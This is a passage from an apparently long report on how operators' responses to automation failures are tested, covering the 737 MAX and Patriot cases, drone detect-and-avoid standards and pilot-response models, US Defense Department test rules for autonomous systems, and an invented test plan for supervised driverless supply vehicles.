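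Unlike the Lion Air crews, the Ethiopian crew also had an FAA emergency directive, issued in November 2018, that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to turn off the trim motor with the cutout switches and leave it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder showed brief electric trim adjustments that were possible only with the motor back on, and MCAS then lowered the nose again. Practice in a simulator teaches more than a written instruction, so better training might still have saved them. But the crew had identified the right switches, so ignorance of the procedure cannot fully explain the crash.

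After 2003, the Army added incidents like those in Iraq to Patriot training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He partly blames training that is still too short and postings that move soldiers on before they become proficient. He also doubts that anyone knows how to train people adequately to supervise such a system, since people are poor at staying vigilant for long periods, as the laboratory experiments on watching automation also suggest.

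Better training would probably have helped in both cases, and more so with Patriot. A test can measure how much it would have helped. Blaming training is also hard to reconcile with Boeing's own assumption that countering the failure would not take exceptional skill. If only unusually good crews can cope, the system needs a different hazard rating.

### Changes to certification

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to take better account of human factors in its rules and processes. A provision reproduced at 49 U.S.C. § 44516 also requires manufacturers to identify any technical basis for their findings about what crews need to learn.

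The most detailed guidance on testing came in 2022 from CATA, a joint body of the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* recommends tests in which pilots do not know in advance what will fail. At least three to five crews should take part, with a wide range of training and experience. Observers should record hesitation and unexpected strategies as well as errors, then interview the crew. Questionnaires alone are not enough. All four authorities had also seen manufacturers assess only workload, and considered this insufficient. The guidance explains how to comply with existing rules and adds no new requirements.

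EASA has gone further in addressing manufacturers' assumptions about crews. IFAirworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* summarises an EASA memorandum that sets out a method for validating what manufacturers expect crews to do, including how they recognise and diagnose a failure. EASA's *Final Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-A-003* covers aircraft already in service and helps manufacturers decide whether reports of how crews intervened point to an unsafe condition. The Lion Air crew who landed safely produced this kind of evidence, and Boeing and the FAA then had more than four months before the Ethiopian crash to ask how other crews would respond.

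The FAA issued new standards for system safety assessments in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Earlier that year, in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) had still listed the assessment of manufacturers' assumptions about response times and error rates as a research gap. They also warned that response times in seconds do not transfer well from one situation to another, so a regulator can't solve the problem by writing a standard reaction time into the rules.

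In December 2025, prompted by the 737 MAX, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association published *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests*. It recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum flying hours and some with more than 3,000. It rules out test pilots who helped to design the system or the scenarios, and warns that training that dwells on one alert may lead crews to expect that failure. The advice is sensible, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

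Seven years after the NTSB asked for a standard method of validating assumptions about pilots' responses to failures, the FAA does not appear to have published one. Its 2026 drafts cover other subjects. One updates guidance on cockpit controls such as touchscreens and switches, according to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular* (2026). The three listed in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Advisory Circulars (ACs) Open for Comment* in late November did not concern pilots' responses to failures. The FAA's *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, a list of guidance updated in September 2025, includes no document devoted to validating such assumptions, though a document with a broader title could contain advice on the subject.

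The aircraft itself has changed more. EconoTimes reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) that the FAA certified the 737-10, the largest MAX, on 20 October 2026, which triggered deadlines for safety upgrades to MAX aircraft registered in the United States. Boeing (2026) lists an enhanced angle-of-attack system among the new model's safety features. More reliable readings should make this failure rarer, but they provide no evidence about how crews would respond to a different one.

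### The missing test

Both systems needed a test in which typical operators unexpectedly faced a realistic failure with all its confusing symptoms.

| | Patriot | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | False missile track near a friendly aircraft | One angle-of-attack sensor reads too high after take-off |
| Symptoms | No reply to the identification signal, weak data links, an ambiguous order | Stick shaker, conflicting airspeed and altitude, repeated nose-down movements |
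| Operators | Ordinary crews, hours into a quiet shift | Airline pilots with varied experience |
| Correct response | Hold fire or abort the missile | Restore trim, then cut off the motor and leave it off |

Testers would record how many crews made the correct response and how much time they had left. For Patriot, testers would have to include real missile attacks, because otherwise a crew that never fired would get a perfect score. The false track should also be about as rare as in war, appearing among hundreds of friendly aircraft that the software classifies correctly.

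It is hard to surprise pilots in a simulator, because they expect something to break and each crew can meet a particular failure unprepared only once. Testers can make the timing less predictable by including uneventful flights and unrelated failures. If the manufacturer changes the design after a bad result, it needs new crews to test the change.

Three to five crews are also too few to show that nearly every crew would cope, for the same statistical reason as in takeover trials in cars. If one crew in five would mishandle the failure, there is still a 33 per cent chance that five crews would all handle it correctly. At that failure rate, a manufacturer would need to test 14 crews for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mishandle it. A small test can still be useful if observers notice that successful crews hesitated or were confused, but it is weak support for a hazard rating that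 relies on almost every crew responding correctly.

When a bigger test is impractical, designers can make safety depend less on the crew. MCAS could have ignored its sensors whenever they disagreed. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These would protect pilots even when a battery's crew has only seconds to decide and trusts the wrong track.

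## Drones that must avoid other aircraft: putting measured pilot responses into a safety standard

To decide how much warning a drone's pilot needs to avoid another aircraft, American researchers measured pilots' responses before writing the requirements. Boeing, by contrast, rated the danger of MCAS using assumptions about pilots that it had not tested under realistic conditions.

Aviation rules require pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft. A remote pilot can't look out of the window, so she relies on a detect-and-avoid system. Sensors on the drone find nearby aircraft, software predicts whether any will come too close, and a display on the ground warns the pilot. She chooses a manoeuvre and sends it to the drone. If she does nothing, the drone normally stays on its course.

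In 2012, Congress told the FAA to write rules for drones that share the sky with crewed aircraft. The technical requirements came from a committee of RTCA, an organisation in which government and industry experts develop aviation standards. NASA ran pilot simulations for the committee. RTCA published the standard, DO-365, in 2017 as *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems*. The first edition covered drones flying to or from high-altitude or military airspace, which were assumed to weigh more than 55 pounds (25 kg).

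### How close is too close?

Pilots of crewed aircraft must stay "well clear" of one another, and they judge for themselves what that means. Testers can't count failures against a private judgement, so the committee turned it into numbers. As Guendel, Kuffner and Maki (2017), in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*, explain, a drone loses well clear when three things are true at once:

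- The two aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically.
- On their present courses, they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- A measure of the time left, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

Modified tau = (distance² − 4,000²) ÷ (distance × closing speed)

Distances are in feet and speed is in feet per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 400 knots reach 35 seconds when they are about 4 nautical miles apart. If one is overtaking the other at a closing speed of only 60 knots, they reach it at about 1 nautical mile. The formula subtracts the 4,000 feet because simply dividing distance by closing speed would have let the overtaking aircraft come within 0.6 nautical miles before reaching 35 seconds.

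A loss of well clear means an aircraft has failed to keep a margin from another aircraft, and most losses are far from a crash. Researchers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### What pilots need to see

NASA tested a series of displays in simulators. *NASA UAS Integration Into the NAS Project Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Shively and Fern, 2016) reports that pilots in the first simulation failed to stay well clear of other aircraft in 28 to 55 per cent of encounters, depending on the display. The rates in later simulations were much lower, but NASA also improved its test procedures between simulations, so comparisons within one simulation are better evidence about the displays.

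*Piloted “Well Clear” Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) contains the most informative comparison. Sixteen military drone pilots each flew four simulated missions, with a different display each time, and met six to eight aircraft per mission. Two air traffic controllers talked to them by radio and approved every manoeuvre they requested. Half the pilots saw the exact positions of the other aircraft, and half saw positions with realistic sensor errors.

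| Display | Help with choosing a manoeuvre | Encounters in which the pilot lost well clear |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | None, only alerts and the other aircraft's position | Just under 20% |
| Vector planner | An arrow that the pilot turns to check one heading at a time | About 10% |
| Stratway+ | Coloured bands over all unsafe headings and altitudes | 6% |
| Omni Bands | The same, with the colour showing how urgent the threat is | 4% |

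Both band displays did significantly better than information alone, but the difference between them could have been due to chance. Sensor errors did not clearly change the number of losses.

More warning time did not make up for a lack of guidance. Even with 70 to 80 seconds' notice, pilots whose displays gave only information lost well clear in 9 of 36 encounters, compared with 8 of 96 on the other displays. Some pilots made too small a turn. Others avoided the aircraft but returned to their route too early, an error that extra notice at the start can't prevent.

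The percentages in the table exclude losses of well clear that Mueller and colleagues did not consider the pilot's responsibility, mainly those in which the other aircraft turned towards the drone with ten seconds' warning or less. This is fair when comparing displays, but real aircraft also turn without warning, so the figures understate how often well clear would be lost. Shively and Fern report lower rates for the same simulation, from 9 per cent with information only to none with Omni Bands, but the displays rank in the same order.

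The committee made guidance of this type a minimum requirement. *Validation of Minimum Display Requirements for a UAS Detect and Avoid System* (Rorie, Fern and colleagues, 2017) reports that displays recommending a single manoeuvre had produced faster responses in earlier simulations, but that the researchers thought these displays would be too hard to certify. A separate FAA study found that bands had the same benefit when tested on other control stations and with a more varied group of pilots, including some who had flown only crewed aircraft.

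### From response times to alert times

The simulations also produced the response times needed to decide how early an alert must come. When pilots first received a corrective alert, which tells them to agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control, they took about 24 seconds on average to send it to the drone. When the first alert was a warning, which tells them to manoeuvre immediately, they took about 14 seconds. Shively and Fern attribute the ten-second difference to the conversation with the controller, and add up the time needed before the two aircraft are closest:

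| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Pilot notices the alert, then chooses and enters a manoeuvre | 15 seconds |
| Pilot and controller agree on it | 10 seconds |
| Drone carries it out | 30 seconds |
| Margin for staying well clear | 35 seconds |
| Total | 90 seconds |

The draft standard therefore set the corrective alert to start 55 seconds before the loss of well clear, about 90 seconds before the closest approach. An alert that early requires the drone's sensors to detect other aircraft about 8 nautical miles away, so the pilots' response times helped determine how powerful the radar must be.

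A NASA white paper points out that larger alert thresholds, which warn pilots earlier, may prevent more losses of well-clear separation but can also make pilots manoeuvre unnecessarily. This happened even with the thresholds NASA tested. Aircraft often pass 500 feet above or below each other, only 50 feet more than the well-clear limit, and small sensor errors made some of these safe passes set off alerts.

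The warning came 25 seconds before the loss of well clear. A pilot who takes 15 seconds to respond leaves the drone only ten seconds to start turning, so conflicts that begin with a warning are much harder to resolve. In NASA's last simulation before the standard came out, 16 new pilots flew with the draft standard's minimum display. Rorie and colleagues counted 16 losses of well clear in 466 encounters, and in 11 of those losses the pilot had less than 25 seconds' notice.

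Two of the other five losses occurred because the pilot sent the manoeuvre without noticing that the altitude bands had changed. As a result, the requirements gained a rule on where the display must show altitude guidance. Pilots in an earlier experiment had said that they ignored the altitude bands because of where the bands appeared on the screen.

### A statistical model of the pilot

A test with sixteen pilots can show which display is better, but not how often a drone will nearly hit another aircraft over years of flying. Guendel and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the U.S. military, therefore built a computer model that imitates pilots' responses and can simulate millions of encounters.

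They ran three experiments of their own. The first two had 26 and 27 drone pilots, and the third had 50 pilots of crewed aircraft. Together the experiments yielded about 4,800 avoidance manoeuvres. The model reproduces the timing and choice of manoeuvres without trying to represent what pilots think:

1. After an alert, it waits for a random time, 5 seconds on average, while the "pilot" notices the alert and makes a plan.
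2. It waits another 11 seconds on average for the controller's approval, but skips or breaks off this step if there is a warning.
3. It picks a direction. If the guidance shows a safe turn on either side, it takes the smaller one 80 per cent of the time, and always if the two differ by more than 40 degrees. It then chooses between turning and changing altitude, depending partly on how agile the drone is.
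4. It picks the size of the manoeuvre. If it takes the smaller turn, it goes about 30 degrees further than the guidance requires, on average.
5. It waits 3 seconds on average while the "pilot" enters the command.
6. If the conflict continues, it waits again and may choose another manoeuvre.

The model's average delays add up to 19 seconds with a controller and 8 seconds without. The pilots in NASA's last simulation took 18 to 19 seconds after a corrective alert and 8 to 12 seconds after a warning. This agreement is encouraging because NASA's simulation used different pilots and a different simulator, although the model's controller delay came from NASA's own recordings.

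Guendel and colleagues also ran the model 1,000 times through each of the 18 encounters in their second experiment. When the results were scaled to the same number of flights, the model lost well clear 34 times and the real pilots 38 times. This close match is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the model's settings came from the same experiment. The model also did substantially better than the pilots in the encounter they found hardest, where the other aircraft turned towards the drone. The real pilots were slower to start manoeuvring, perhaps because some waited for the controller's approval despite the warning. A model that responds too quickly in the hardest encounters will underestimate the danger, even if it is accurate on average.

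### The risk ratio

To find out how much a system helps, researchers compare the same encounters with and without it:

Risk ratio = chance of a near collision per encounter with the system ÷ chance without it

A ratio of 1 means that the system makes no difference, and 0.1 means that it removes nine out of ten near collisions. Both chances are per encounter, so calculating the ratio doesn't require knowing how often drones meet other aircraft, though estimating near collisions per flight hour does.

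The encounters must resemble real traffic, so researchers generate them from statistical models of how aircraft fly. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* describes one that draws on more than 500,000 flight hours of radar tracks. Guendel and colleagues generated a million encounters and ran them twice, first with nobody reacting and then with the detect-and-avoid system and the simulated pilot. The risk ratio was 0.039 for near collisions and 0.132 for losses of well clear.

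So for every 1,000 near collisions without the system, there were 39 with it. The pilot's manoeuvre caused about 17 of these 39, usually because the other aircraft then did something unexpected. Those encounters would have ended safely if the drone had flown straight on. A tester who looked only at the conflicts that pilots resolved would miss this harm.

The example assumed perfect sensors with unlimited range and only one other aircraft at a time, so a real system would probably do worse. The human measurements set the alert times and the display in the first edition, but the committee had no agreed target for the combined performance of pilot and machine, so it had nothing to compare the ratio with. According to RTCA, some members were concerned that no formal safety analysis was available to guide the standard and that nobody had set an overall performance requirement. They also worried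 about equipment with no separate function for avoiding collisions once well clear was lost. The FAA set up a safety panel in response, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2022) later ran a simulation analysis to support the FAA's safety assessment of the standard's second phase.

A standard could require drones to avoid other aircraft at least as well as pilots of crewed aircraft avoid each other by eye. *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2025), a study for the FAA by the university research group ASSURE, describes flight tests of how well pilots see other aircraft.

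### How a few slow pilots change the result

Near collisions depend more on the slowest responses than on the average. The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 encounters would all end in near collisions if nobody acted, and the pilot prevents one whenever she responds within 30 seconds of the warning. Two groups of pilots respond as follows:

| Response time | Group A | Group B |
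|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 450 encounters | 680 encounters |
| 16 seconds | 540 encounters | 280 encounters |
| 40 seconds | 10 encounters | 40 encounters |
| Average response time | 12.6 seconds | 11.5 seconds |
| Risk ratio | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 |

Group B responds faster on average but has four times as many near collisions, so a standard that set only a maximum average response time would favor the more dangerous group.

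Experiments also measure the tail less accurately than the rest of the distribution. Suppose that 1 pilot in 25 is always slow, and that these pilots account for all the slow responses in group B. A study with 16 pilots would then have a 52 per cent chance of including none of them (0.96¹⁶).

In the Lincoln Laboratory model, the delays before a response to a warning follow exponential curves, in which longer delays are steadily rarer. With averages of 5 and 3 seconds, these curves imply that about 0.6 per cent of responses take longer than 30 seconds. That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves, as do estimates for the slowest drivers in takeover studies. The researchers used an exponential curve for the delay between successive manoeuvres because it was convenient, although a different curve fitted their data better.

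Researchers can at least find out how much the answer depends on such choices. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) found that their results for ACAS Xu, a newer avoidance system for drones, depended critically on how they modelled the pilot. With some settings, two drones kept dodging back and forth and could not get past each other. They recommend testing a wide range of pilot behaviour, which would mean publishing a range of risk ratios instead of one figure.

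### Checking the simulations in flight

In 2019, as part of work on the standard's second phase, NASA used real aircraft over the Californian desert to repeat encounters it had previously simulated. *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020) covers seven military pilots who had not taken part in the earlier research. Each controlled a drone with a 22-foot wingspan and met six crewed aircraft. The pilots' maps and radio traffic came from a simulation of the airspace around Oakland, so the flight looked like an ordinary mission to them.

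None of the 42 encounters ended in a loss of well clear. This agrees with the simulations but adds little evidence. Even if pilots lost well clear in 3.4 per cent of encounters, as in the last simulation before the standard, there would be about a 23 per cent chance of seeing no losses in 42.

The response times are more useful. These are for encounters with aircraft that the drone had to find without help from a transponder:

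| First alert | Average response in the simulator | Average response in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 9.4 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Warning | 7.1 seconds | 8.0 seconds |

Pilots took 41 per cent longer to respond to corrective alerts in flight than in the simulator. NASA gives two reasons: more pilots were talking on the same radio frequency, and the alerts lasted longer before they became warnings, so pilots had more time to consult the controller. Pilots obtained approval for 70 per cent of their manoeuvres in response to these alerts in flight, compared with 36 per cent in the simulator. A slower response could therefore mean that a pilot was following the procedure more closely.

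The flights also exposed errors in how the simulations had modelled the drone. It needed four to six seconds to reach its full turning speed, whereas the earlier pilot simulations had let it turn at full speed immediately. It then turned at 5 to 6 degrees per second, not the 7 assumed in NASA's large-scale simulations. A prototype radar did not have enough range, so the team imitated a better one by filtering the positions that the other aircraft broadcast. The flights therefore tested the pilots' timing and the drone's handling, but not a working radar. In 26 of 27 avoidance manoeuvres, the drone turned so far that the other aircraft left the imitation radar's field of view and disappeared from the display for at least 13 seconds.

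### Would pilots respond this way on an ordinary day?

All the pilots in these studies knew they were being tested on how they responded to traffic. Guendel and colleagues allowed for this by setting the model's first delay at 5 seconds, 1.1 seconds longer than the pilots' average in their second experiment (3.9 seconds). The correction is sensible, but nobody has measured whether it is large enough.

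Pilots in that experiment also met conflicts far more often than they would in real operations, with 18 in about two hours. Mueller and colleagues cite an estimate that drones would meet aircraft without transponders less than once in five flight hours. A pilot on a real shift might be reading a message or helping a colleague when the first alert of the week sounds.

Rare alerts are probably less of a problem here than they were for Uber's safety drivers, because the system warns the pilot and she doesn't have to spot the danger herself. She still has to work out where the other aircraft is going and remember how the guidance works. If most of her earlier alerts came from aircraft passing safely 500 feet above, she may also wait to see whether the new alert goes away.

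Some of the model's biases are in the opposite direction. When the experimenters allowed it, pilots often manoeuvred before any alert, which the model doesn't include. But pilots responded more slowly to aircraft that were climbing or descending, averaging 8.6 seconds instead of 4.4 in one experiment. The model doesn't include this difference either, and the errors won't necessarily cancel out.

A better test would give each pilot a long, uneventful shift with one unexpected conflict, but measuring the slowest responses this way would take hundreds of pilots. Once drones with these systems are in regular service, operators could collect much of the same evidence from their control stations by recording the time of every alert and command. Guendel and colleagues say that the model will need re-examining as pilots gain real experience. The laboratory has released the model as software, so other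 researchers could replace its delays with newer ones.

### One pilot with many drones

Every pilot in the simulations and flights controlled one aircraft. A delivery company would rather have one person supervise ten or more, and then a drone may have to wait for that person's attention. The simple fan-out formula leaves out this delay.

Bad weather or a busy airport could easily cause two drones flown by the same pilot to issue warnings at the same moment. If the pilot deals with one before turning to the other, the average response time for the second drone rises from 8 to 16 seconds, based on the model's delays. The chance that the response takes more than 30 seconds rises from 0.6 to 6.4 per cent. This calculation is illustrative and leaves out the time the pilot needs to work out where the second drone is.

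DO-365 initially assumed that a remote pilot, rather than the drone itself, would be responsible for avoiding other aircraft, and its first phase made an additional collision avoidance system optional. Researchers are still working on how to advise that pilot. Tanevska, Kroon and Castellano (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, showed nine professional remote pilots videos of two displays, one with bands of headings to avoid and one that recommends a route. Such a study can show what pilots find clear or confusing, but not how fast they would respond in flight.

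In August 2025, the US FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine flights of smaller drones beyond the operator's sight. It relies largely on automation to keep drones away from other aircraft and allows one person to oversee several flights. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, argues that the rule's success depends on getting its safety architecture right. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

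If the drone starts the manoeuvre itself, the pilot's response time no longer affects the risk ratio for most encounters. The supervisor can still change the result by cancelling a correct manoeuvre because it looks wrong on her screen, or by failing to notice that a drone didn't turn when it should have. DO-365's pilot data don't cover either mistake. To measure them, testers would have to have one person supervise a whole fleet, make the automatic avoidance fail occasionally without warning, and count both the failures she misses and the correct manoeuvres she cancels.

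## How the US Defense Department writes the operator into its tests

A supervisor can undermine a good autonomous system by missing a drone's failure or by cancelling a correct manoeuvre because it looks wrong. Since December 2024, the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has covered part of this problem. It sets out how to run operational tests of autonomous systems and of systems that use AI. The armed services' test agencies plan and carry out these tests. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, which issued the manual, reviews the plans and reports of programmes on its oversight list.

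### What testers must find out about users

The manual requires testers to evaluate two abilities that Boeing assumed airline pilots had. They assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it is operating outside the conditions in which it normally performs well. They also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it so that it doesn't spoil the mission.

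The second ability depends on the first. Suppose a driverless supply vehicle always slows down before it crosses water. A supervisor who knows this will suspect a fault as soon as the vehicle heads into a stream at full speed. Without that knowledge, even a supervisor with equally quick reflexes has no reason to react.

Testers must also evaluate usability, the instructions that users receive, and whether users have confidence in the system. A high confidence score is not necessarily a good result. Patriot crews, for example, had too much confidence in their software.

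These requirements are sound, but the manual gives testers little help in meeting them. It sets no pass mark, no minimum number of users and no maximum reaction time. It tells testers to define what would make a test adequate, but both its examples concern data, such as how far the test data differ from the software's training data. A test with only two operators could do well on both, but two people can't show how often a typical soldier would miss a fault.

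Some of the manual's wording also focuses testers on the machine. It defines "response time" as how quickly the system responds to the user, and "workload" as "how much work the system can handle". Human factors researchers use "workload" to mean the demands on the operator. A test agency could report that a vehicle handles 40 route changes an hour, and so cover "workload", without finding out whether anyone can supervise it. Testers can still measure the operator's workload, because the manual calls for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators under another heading.

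The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, although it lists hallucinations, a typical fault of generative AI, among the problems that test plans must account for. The Department of Defense says it will update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. Until then, the rules don't cover a language-model assistant that proposes routes to a drone supervisor. The exclusion makes sense for the technical tests, which depend on how the software learned, but less so for tests of the user, who has to recognise a bad route whichever kind of software proposed it.

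### Connecting the measures to the mission

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published a framework for testing human-systems integration in April 2024. It covers 13 human concepts, including operator workload. Testers are supposed to start from each mission outcome and link it to operators' actions, survey answers and interviews, since each can be hard to interpret alone. If a convoy arrives late, for example, the logs might show that the supervisor stopped a vehicle six times. She might report in the survey that its behaviour was hard to predict, and explain in the interview that she thought it was about to leave the road.

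The framework also recommends testing with typical users rather than "golden crews", hand-picked experts who make a system look better than it is. The two developers who took turns commanding the OFFSET swarm were a golden crew in this sense.

Its most unusual advice is to commit to measuring situation awareness only when the resources exist to do it properly. Good questions about awareness depend on interviews to work out what an operator must know, which Green and colleagues say take significant time and effort. If a system might affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it, they say an established questionnaire may be enough. If improving awareness is the system's purpose, as with most command and control systems, they want objective measures and a comparison with the equipment it replaces.

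DOT&E has tried to make testers more precise about why they measure the operator. In its 2017 memo, *Survey Pre-Testing and Administration in OT&E*, it said that a plan to "measure operator workload" was not sufficient. Testers had to say whether they would compare workload across test conditions or examine how it affected the system's performance, and justify their questions on that basis. A 2019 memo replaced the 2017 one and ties the measurement of users to whether they accomplish the mission. Under that principle, testers would check whether crews with high workload scores deliver fewer supplies or miss more faults.

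### Testing by role

The department's September 2025 guidebook gives non-binding advice on developmental testing of autonomous systems. The operator's role affects both what testers examine and where they test. According to the department, tests with an operator in or on the loop often need a simulator or another controlled setting, while tests of a machine that works without an operator may need more realistic and changeable surroundings.

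But tests of an operator on the loop also need to be realistic, because a short simulator session full of events can't reproduce a long, quiet shift. The guidebook partly addresses this by recommending tests that account for operators' stress, workload and fatigue.

The document says that measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet mature, and that current ones rely on single-use test cases and don't show how to measure a team's effectiveness. Existing methods also assume that people respond in predictable ways that carry over from one setting to another, an assumption that may not hold under stress. Validating measures of awareness and trust would take significant investment. A programme manager who reads this could reasonably conclude that the operator is the hardest part of the system to test, and might be tempted to leave that testing until last.

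The guidebook also warns against fixed numerical targets, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a contract required an average workload rating below 50, the manufacturer could meet it by removing alerts from the display. The supervisor would feel less busy but miss more faults. A test plan should therefore base its pass mark on a measure closer to the mission, such as the share of faults that the supervisor stops in time.

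Another of the guidebook's methods is failure path testing, in which testers deliberately cause a fault and follow what happens. The guidebook's examples are mostly technical, such as lost networks, slow responses, crashes and invalid inputs. Testers check whether the system reports the error and recovers. For a supervised system, they can use the same faults to see what the supervisor does.

### A test plan for a supervised vehicle

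The plan below is an invented example of how testers could meet the manual's requirements. In it, the Army wants to buy driverless supply vehicles. A soldier on the loop follows them on a map from a command post, can open their camera views, and can stop or reroute any of them. She also has to answer the radio.

The possible combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action run into the billions, so testers have to choose a few factors that are likely to matter. This plan varies three:

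| Factor | Easy setting | Hard setting | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per supervisor | 2 | 4 | Supervisor |
| Radio traffic | 5 calls an hour | 40 calls an hour | Supervisor |
| Track | Clear gravel | Overgrown | Machine |

Tall grass can confuse a vehicle's sensors and make its position estimate less certain, though anyone looking at the camera view sees only grass. The track therefore puts more strain on the vehicle than on the supervisor, while the radio puts more strain on the supervisor.

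Three factors with two settings each give eight combinations. The testers recruit 48 soldiers from ordinary transport units and give them the same training that future users will get. Each soldier does four 90-minute runs in a simulator. The testers choose her four combinations so that she meets each setting of every factor twice. With four simulators working in parallel, the 192 runs take 72 hours.

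One of her runs has no fault. Each of the other three contains one event, and the order of the four runs is random:

- **Announced fault:** A fallen tree blocks the track. The vehicle stops and requests help.
- **Silent fault:** An error in the vehicle's map leads it off the route towards a washed-out bridge. No alarm sounds.
- **Correct surprise:** The vehicle leaves the planned route to avoid a real hazard, as its designers intended.

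Each soldier meets each event only once, so she can't practise it. The simulator freezes for SAGAT questions only in the run without a fault, for the same reason that Kaber and Endsley kept freezes and failures apart in their box game. Testers can check whether the questions influence later runs by comparing soldiers who do the fault-free run first with those who do it last.

Each of the manual's requirements needs something that testers can count or time:

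| What testers want to know | What they record |
|---|---|
| Can she predict the vehicle? | Correct answers to questions such as "Which way will vehicle 2 turn at the next fork?" |
| Does she recognise unexpected behaviour? | Seconds from the first visible sign of the fault to her first response |
| Does she react correctly? | Silent faults stopped in time; correct detours cancelled |
| How busy is she? | Spoken rating from 1 to 7 every ten minutes; NASA-TLX after the run |
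| Does the unit accomplish its mission? | Loads delivered on time; vehicles lost |

#### A bad machine or an overloaded operator?

Suppose that 12 of the 48 soldiers fail to stop the vehicle before the washed-out bridge. A miss rate of 25 per cent is alarming, but it doesn't tell the Army what to fix. *Users Are Part of the System*, by Freeman, Avery and Wojton (2017), recommends accounting for engineering and human factors at the same time, and this plan makes that possible. Each combination of track and radio traffic had 12 silent faults, and the same total could come from very different patterns:

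| | Clear track, few calls | Clear track, many calls | Overgrown track, few calls | Overgrown track, many calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 1 missed | 1 missed | 5 missed | 5 missed |
| Pattern B | 1 missed | 5 missed | 1 missed | 5 missed |
| Pattern C | 0 missed | 1 missed | 1 missed | 10 missed |

In pattern A, soldiers miss more faults on overgrown tracks even when the radio is quiet. This suggests that the problem lies with the machine, so giving them an assistant probably wouldn't help much. In pattern B, the number of missed faults depends on the radio traffic, and the cheapest remedy may be to have someone else answer the radio. In pattern C, soldiers can cope with either problem alone but not both, so the Army could improve the sensors or reduce the radio calls, whichever costs less.

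In pattern A, soldiers miss 10 of 24 faults on overgrown tracks and 2 of 24 on clear ones. If the track made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still appear in about 1.7 per cent of tests. A gap of 8 against 4, or wider, would appear in about 32 per cent, so even a test with 48 soldiers can't reliably detect a modest effect. Such a test also can't show that misses are rare, because even if all 48 soldiers stopped the vehicle, the true miss rate could be as high as 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

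A vehicle that struggles with tall grass will probably request help more often, so a bad machine can overload its operator. The simulator therefore sends the same number of routine requests per vehicle on both kinds of track, because otherwise workload might explain pattern A. The testers then have to count the requests the real vehicles send, because a supervisor in the field will have to deal with all of them.

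#### What the logs add

The testers can also examine each miss individually. The vehicle travels at 5 metres per second and leaves its route 200 metres before the bridge. A "stop" command takes one second to arrive, during which the vehicle covers 5 metres, and braking takes another 10 metres:

Time limit for pressing "stop" = (200 − 5 − 10) ÷ 5 = 37 seconds

Two soldiers both press the button after 39 seconds:

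| | Soldier 1 | Soldier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Map first shows the vehicle off its route | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Soldier opens the camera view | 35 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Soldier presses "stop" | 39 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Time from first sign to "stop" | 6 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Radio calls answered in between | 0 | 4 |

Both soldiers responded two seconds too late, so a test that timed only the response to the fault would rate them as equally slow. Soldier 1 reacted within six seconds of the first sign on her map, which means the machine showed her the problem too late. Soldier 2 had the information for more than half a minute while she was answering calls, which suggests overload. If she had answered no calls and had just rated her workload at 1 out of 7, the same delay would suggest that she had stopped checking the map.

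For this comparison, the testers should use the last spoken rating before the fault, because a soldier who has just lost a vehicle may rate the whole run as more demanding simply because it ended badly. Randomly assigned radio traffic is better evidence than any rating, since a soldier's performance can't affect how many calls the testers planned for her.

#### Telling faults from correct surprises

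A nervous supervisor could stop every silent fault by halting a vehicle whenever it did anything odd, but she would deliver very little. The correct surprises reveal this. Suppose the manufacturer offers a second display, and the testers repeat the trial with 48 new soldiers:

| | Silent faults stopped | Correct detours cancelled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First display | 36 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 1.82 |
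| Second display | 42 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 1.15 |

The last column is a standard measure of how well people tell two kinds of event apart:

d′ = z(share of faults stopped) − z(share of correct detours cancelled)

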